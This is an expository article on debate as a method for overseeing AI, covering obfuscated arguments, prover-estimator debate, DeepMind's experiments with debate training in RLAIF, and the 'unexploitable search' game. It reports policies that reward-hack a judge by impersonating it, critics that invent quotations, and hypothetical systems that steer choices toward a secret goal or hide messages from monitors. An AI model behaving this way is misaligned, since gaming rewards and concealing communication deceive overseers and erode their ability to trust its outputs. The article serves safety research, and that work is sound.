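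Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the author from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what the dispute will be about, and can show the judge the answers. If the copy says that "the usual dose" means the adult dose, the author can't change the meaning later without contradicting itself. The team found this promising in several practical examples. Human debaters can't copy themselves, so the team had to approximate the rule, partly by relying on the debaters' good faith.

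### Flaws that nobody can locate

Cross-examination doesn't help when the opponent doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often create this problem with obfuscated arguments, which the 2025 safety case also has to address.

Suppose a research report reaches a false conclusion through 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but has time to check only 50 steps. If every step looks equally plausible, the opponent finds the error 5% of the time. In the other 95% of debates, it can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

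The judge has no good rule for such cases. If an output passes whenever the opponent can't name a flaw, a liar can win by making the argument long enough to hide one. If it fails whenever the opponent insists there is a hidden flaw, long arguments that are correct fail too. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might be an important limitation of debate.

The author cannot always write out every step in a form that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning that is short for an AI system can become too long in that form for even the system to write out. The debaters then have to break the reasoning into parts and explore only some of them, which gives a dishonest debater the chance to hide the error.

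### Estimating probabilities instead of naming the flaw

In earlier debate protocols, the opponent had to choose which subclaim to dispute. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator, Bob, only has to give a probability to each subclaim made by the prover, Alice. Alice then has to find a subclaim that Bob misjudged and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can locate the flaw in Alice's argument, Bob wins.

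A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose a conclusion depends on 200 subclaims, and as far as either debater can tell, each is true with probability 99.5%, independently of the others. Bob assigns 99.5% to each. Alice can't identify one where he is wrong, so she can't gain by disputing any of them. But the chance that all 200 are true is only

$$0.995^{200}\approx 0.37,$$

so the argument fails to establish its conclusion, although Bob never said where the error was.

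Honest arguments can fail in the same way. Suppose Alice knows that each subclaim is 99.99% likely to be true, which makes the conclusion 98% likely. If Bob says each is only 99.5% likely, the conclusion's probability drops to 37%, and Alice has to win a dispute over about half a percentage point. The stability condition excludes arguments like this.

An argument is more stable if it relies on many separate pieces of evidence and needs only most of them to be right. With 15 independent pieces that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 99.6% of the time. Lowering each probability to 75% reduces that only to 98.3%.

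The researchers prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even without stability. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

When Alice obtains stability by combining evidence, the second result also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If all 15 come from the same faulty dataset, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. A research report that cites 15 studies can have this weakness, so someone would have to establish the studies' independence by other means.

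The second result also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob adapts to it, but in ordinary training both debaters keep changing. The proof needs Alice's strategy to be fixed because it constructs Bob by repeatedly playing her against herself.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a simpler form of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model's verdicts serve as the reward. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to compute the reward.

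One copy of the policy, Alice, writes a solution. In debate training, a second copy, Bob, reads it and writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the share against her, apart from penalties for breaking the format or length rules. The same model learns both roles. In the baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution.

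The table gives the highest accuracy on problems that were not part of the training data.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Known answers beat the judge alone by 4.67 points before rounding, and the critic gained 2.11 of them, so debate recovered

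$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the third column more important than the peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its best is safer than one that requires stopping at the right moment.

In the baseline, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, use authoritative language, and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included impersonation. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice did not develop the same behaviors, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

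The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the evidence for it has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, and compared them with three baseline runs and a single run with known answers. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained debate at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems. The baseline runs differed only in their random seeds and none tested slower learning, so it is unclear how much of the delay in hacking comes from it.

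Two other attempts to help the judge did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, Alice learned to exploit it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When Alice had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Both results suggest that a comparison or a series of small checks is not automatically harder to exploit, though neither concerns rubrics directly.

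Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. One critique then protected accuracy less well, but letting Alice answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with one critique.

### How the critic exploits the judge

Bob also learned to mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long responses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers then limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized Bob for exceeding the limit, but still let him reason privately at any length.

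The limit prevented the collapse but did not make Bob honest. One version of his instructions required him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned him nothing. His critiques pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution and used capital letters for emphasis.

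Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider it a failure in itself if Bob lies. They compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. After training, developers keep only Alice's first response and discard the critique, so Bob's role is to pressure her into producing better solutions. They are less comfortable with the tricks, because a limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. A reviewer of a 100-page report might need more than 150 words to show that two distant passages conflict.

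A separate experiment suggests that truthful criticism is hard to teach with this judge. The researchers kept Alice fixed and used known answers to train Bob. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, but made slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give Bob a clear signal, or its verdicts may have been too hard to change.

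Kenton and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. Debate training also made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, one key difference is that Wells and colleagues used an easier dataset, and their policy could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the policy by limiting the length of its reasoning.

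DeepMind's results all concern math problems with known final answers. The disputed question was whether the final answer was right, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer counted as a success. Kenton and colleagues warn that the judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a critic would get a policy to put the urgent advice first or to stop padding a report.

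Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model's judgments in place of the correct answers when testing on such tasks. Like the panels that check rubric rewards, that model might make the same mistakes as the training judge.

### Outputs with no flaw anyone can show

Even a perfect opponent has nothing to criticize in an output without a visible flaw. Pfau and Irving (2025) point out in *Unexploitable search* that a harmful AI system could exploit this whenever a task has many good answers, which they call the exploitable search problem.

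Suppose two brands of children's painkiller are equally good, and a chatbot always recommends the same one. Each reply is correct and no parent has reason to complain, but over a million replies the chatbot has promoted one company. In Pfau and Irving's own example, an AI system advises researchers on which experiments to run. Every suggestion is sound, but the system consistently leaves out things the researchers have overlooked.

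The paper uses two rewards to describe the problem. Developers can measure a visible reward $R$, and many outputs score close to the maximum on it. A misaligned system picks whichever of these outputs score highest on a secret reward $S$. It could also use its choices to hide messages. If a prompt has 1,024 equally good replies, choosing among them can encode 10 bits that a later copy of the system might read.

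Choosing at random among the good outputs would prevent both. Developers can reward a model for varied output, but Pfau and Irving doubt that training would reach the ideal distribution. A model could also vary its output in ways that don't affect safety, such as by renaming a program's variables while keeping the same security hole.

They propose a game in which variety matters only when it affects something that an opponent might care about:

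1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice writes an output.
3. If the test doesn't label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can write an output that scores about as well and passes the test.

In the painkiller example, Bob could secretly label one of the brands evil. If Alice names brand A with probability $p$, he wins with probability $p$ by labeling A and $1-p$ by labeling B. Alice minimizes his best chance of winning by setting $p=1/2$, so she can no longer favor a brand. With $N$ equally good outputs and unlimited computing power, she chooses each with probability $1/N$.

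### What the one-half bound requires

Random choice is safe only if enough of the high-scoring outputs are good. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would hold if every bad output were a good one with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without lowering the score much. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good, and present this as a first, weak goal.

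The assumption that every bad output has a good one nearby is too weak to give the bound of one half. If one clean program has nine versions, each with a different hidden security hole, every bad version has a good one nearby, but a random choice among the ten is good only 10% of the time. The bound requires at least as many good outputs as bad ones, for example because each bad output has its own good partner. Pfau and Irving note that a more detailed analysis would have to define "near".

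They also concede that with unlimited computing power, their game leads to the same result as rewarding variety directly. They hope the game will work better in practice because Bob can define his tests with short prompts. There is probably no short prompt for an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice wouldn't have to vary the names. The game works only if short prompts can describe every kind of harmful output. It also fails if Alice and Bob share a harmful goal and cooperate.

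### Objections and replies

One comment on the post disputes the example about research advice. It argues that if people would recognize the omission once someone pointed it out, a reward that compares two pieces of advice would favor the one that includes the missing point, and a system that left it out would simply be underperforming. Debate could then handle the problem, provided the models try to find such objections. The hard cases are problems that people can't recognize even with the best explanation.

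One author replied that two kinds of case remain. In the first, a model may easily find a harmful output but struggle to produce an argument that people would accept. In the second, harm can build up over many steps, none of which looks wrong to a judge who sees only that step.

In the same thread, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the game could make a harmless system worse. If Alice always writes good outputs, Bob can reverse his test and label good outputs evil. Alice can then do better by sometimes writing bad outputs, and might end up doing so half the time. Greenblatt sees no way to reduce that share to almost none.

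The author answers that good outputs normally far outnumber bad ones with a similar score, so a random choice among them would almost always be good. Greenblatt objects that this describes the ideal random choice that the restricted tests were meant to replace. The author agrees that restricting the tests makes a significant difference and distinguishes three aims. The game might keep a model from always giving the same kind of answer, and it might make it hard for a model to pursue one hidden goal across many tasks. Making every kind of harmful output rare would require a very strong assumption, which the author doubts would hold for hidden security holes in code.

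Greenblatt prefers to keep the model close to human behavior. People would continue partly finished outputs as well and as safely as they can, a second model would learn to imitate them, and training would penalize the first model for departing from the second. This directly discourages choices no person would make. The author thinks the penalty could be useful but expects it to keep the system near human ability and require a steady supply of skilled people.

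The author also describes an experiment that could provide good evidence for the game. Developers would first train a model to write code with security holes, then train it on the game. If the rate of security holes returned to normal within a reasonable number of steps, the author would be fairly confident that the method was useful.
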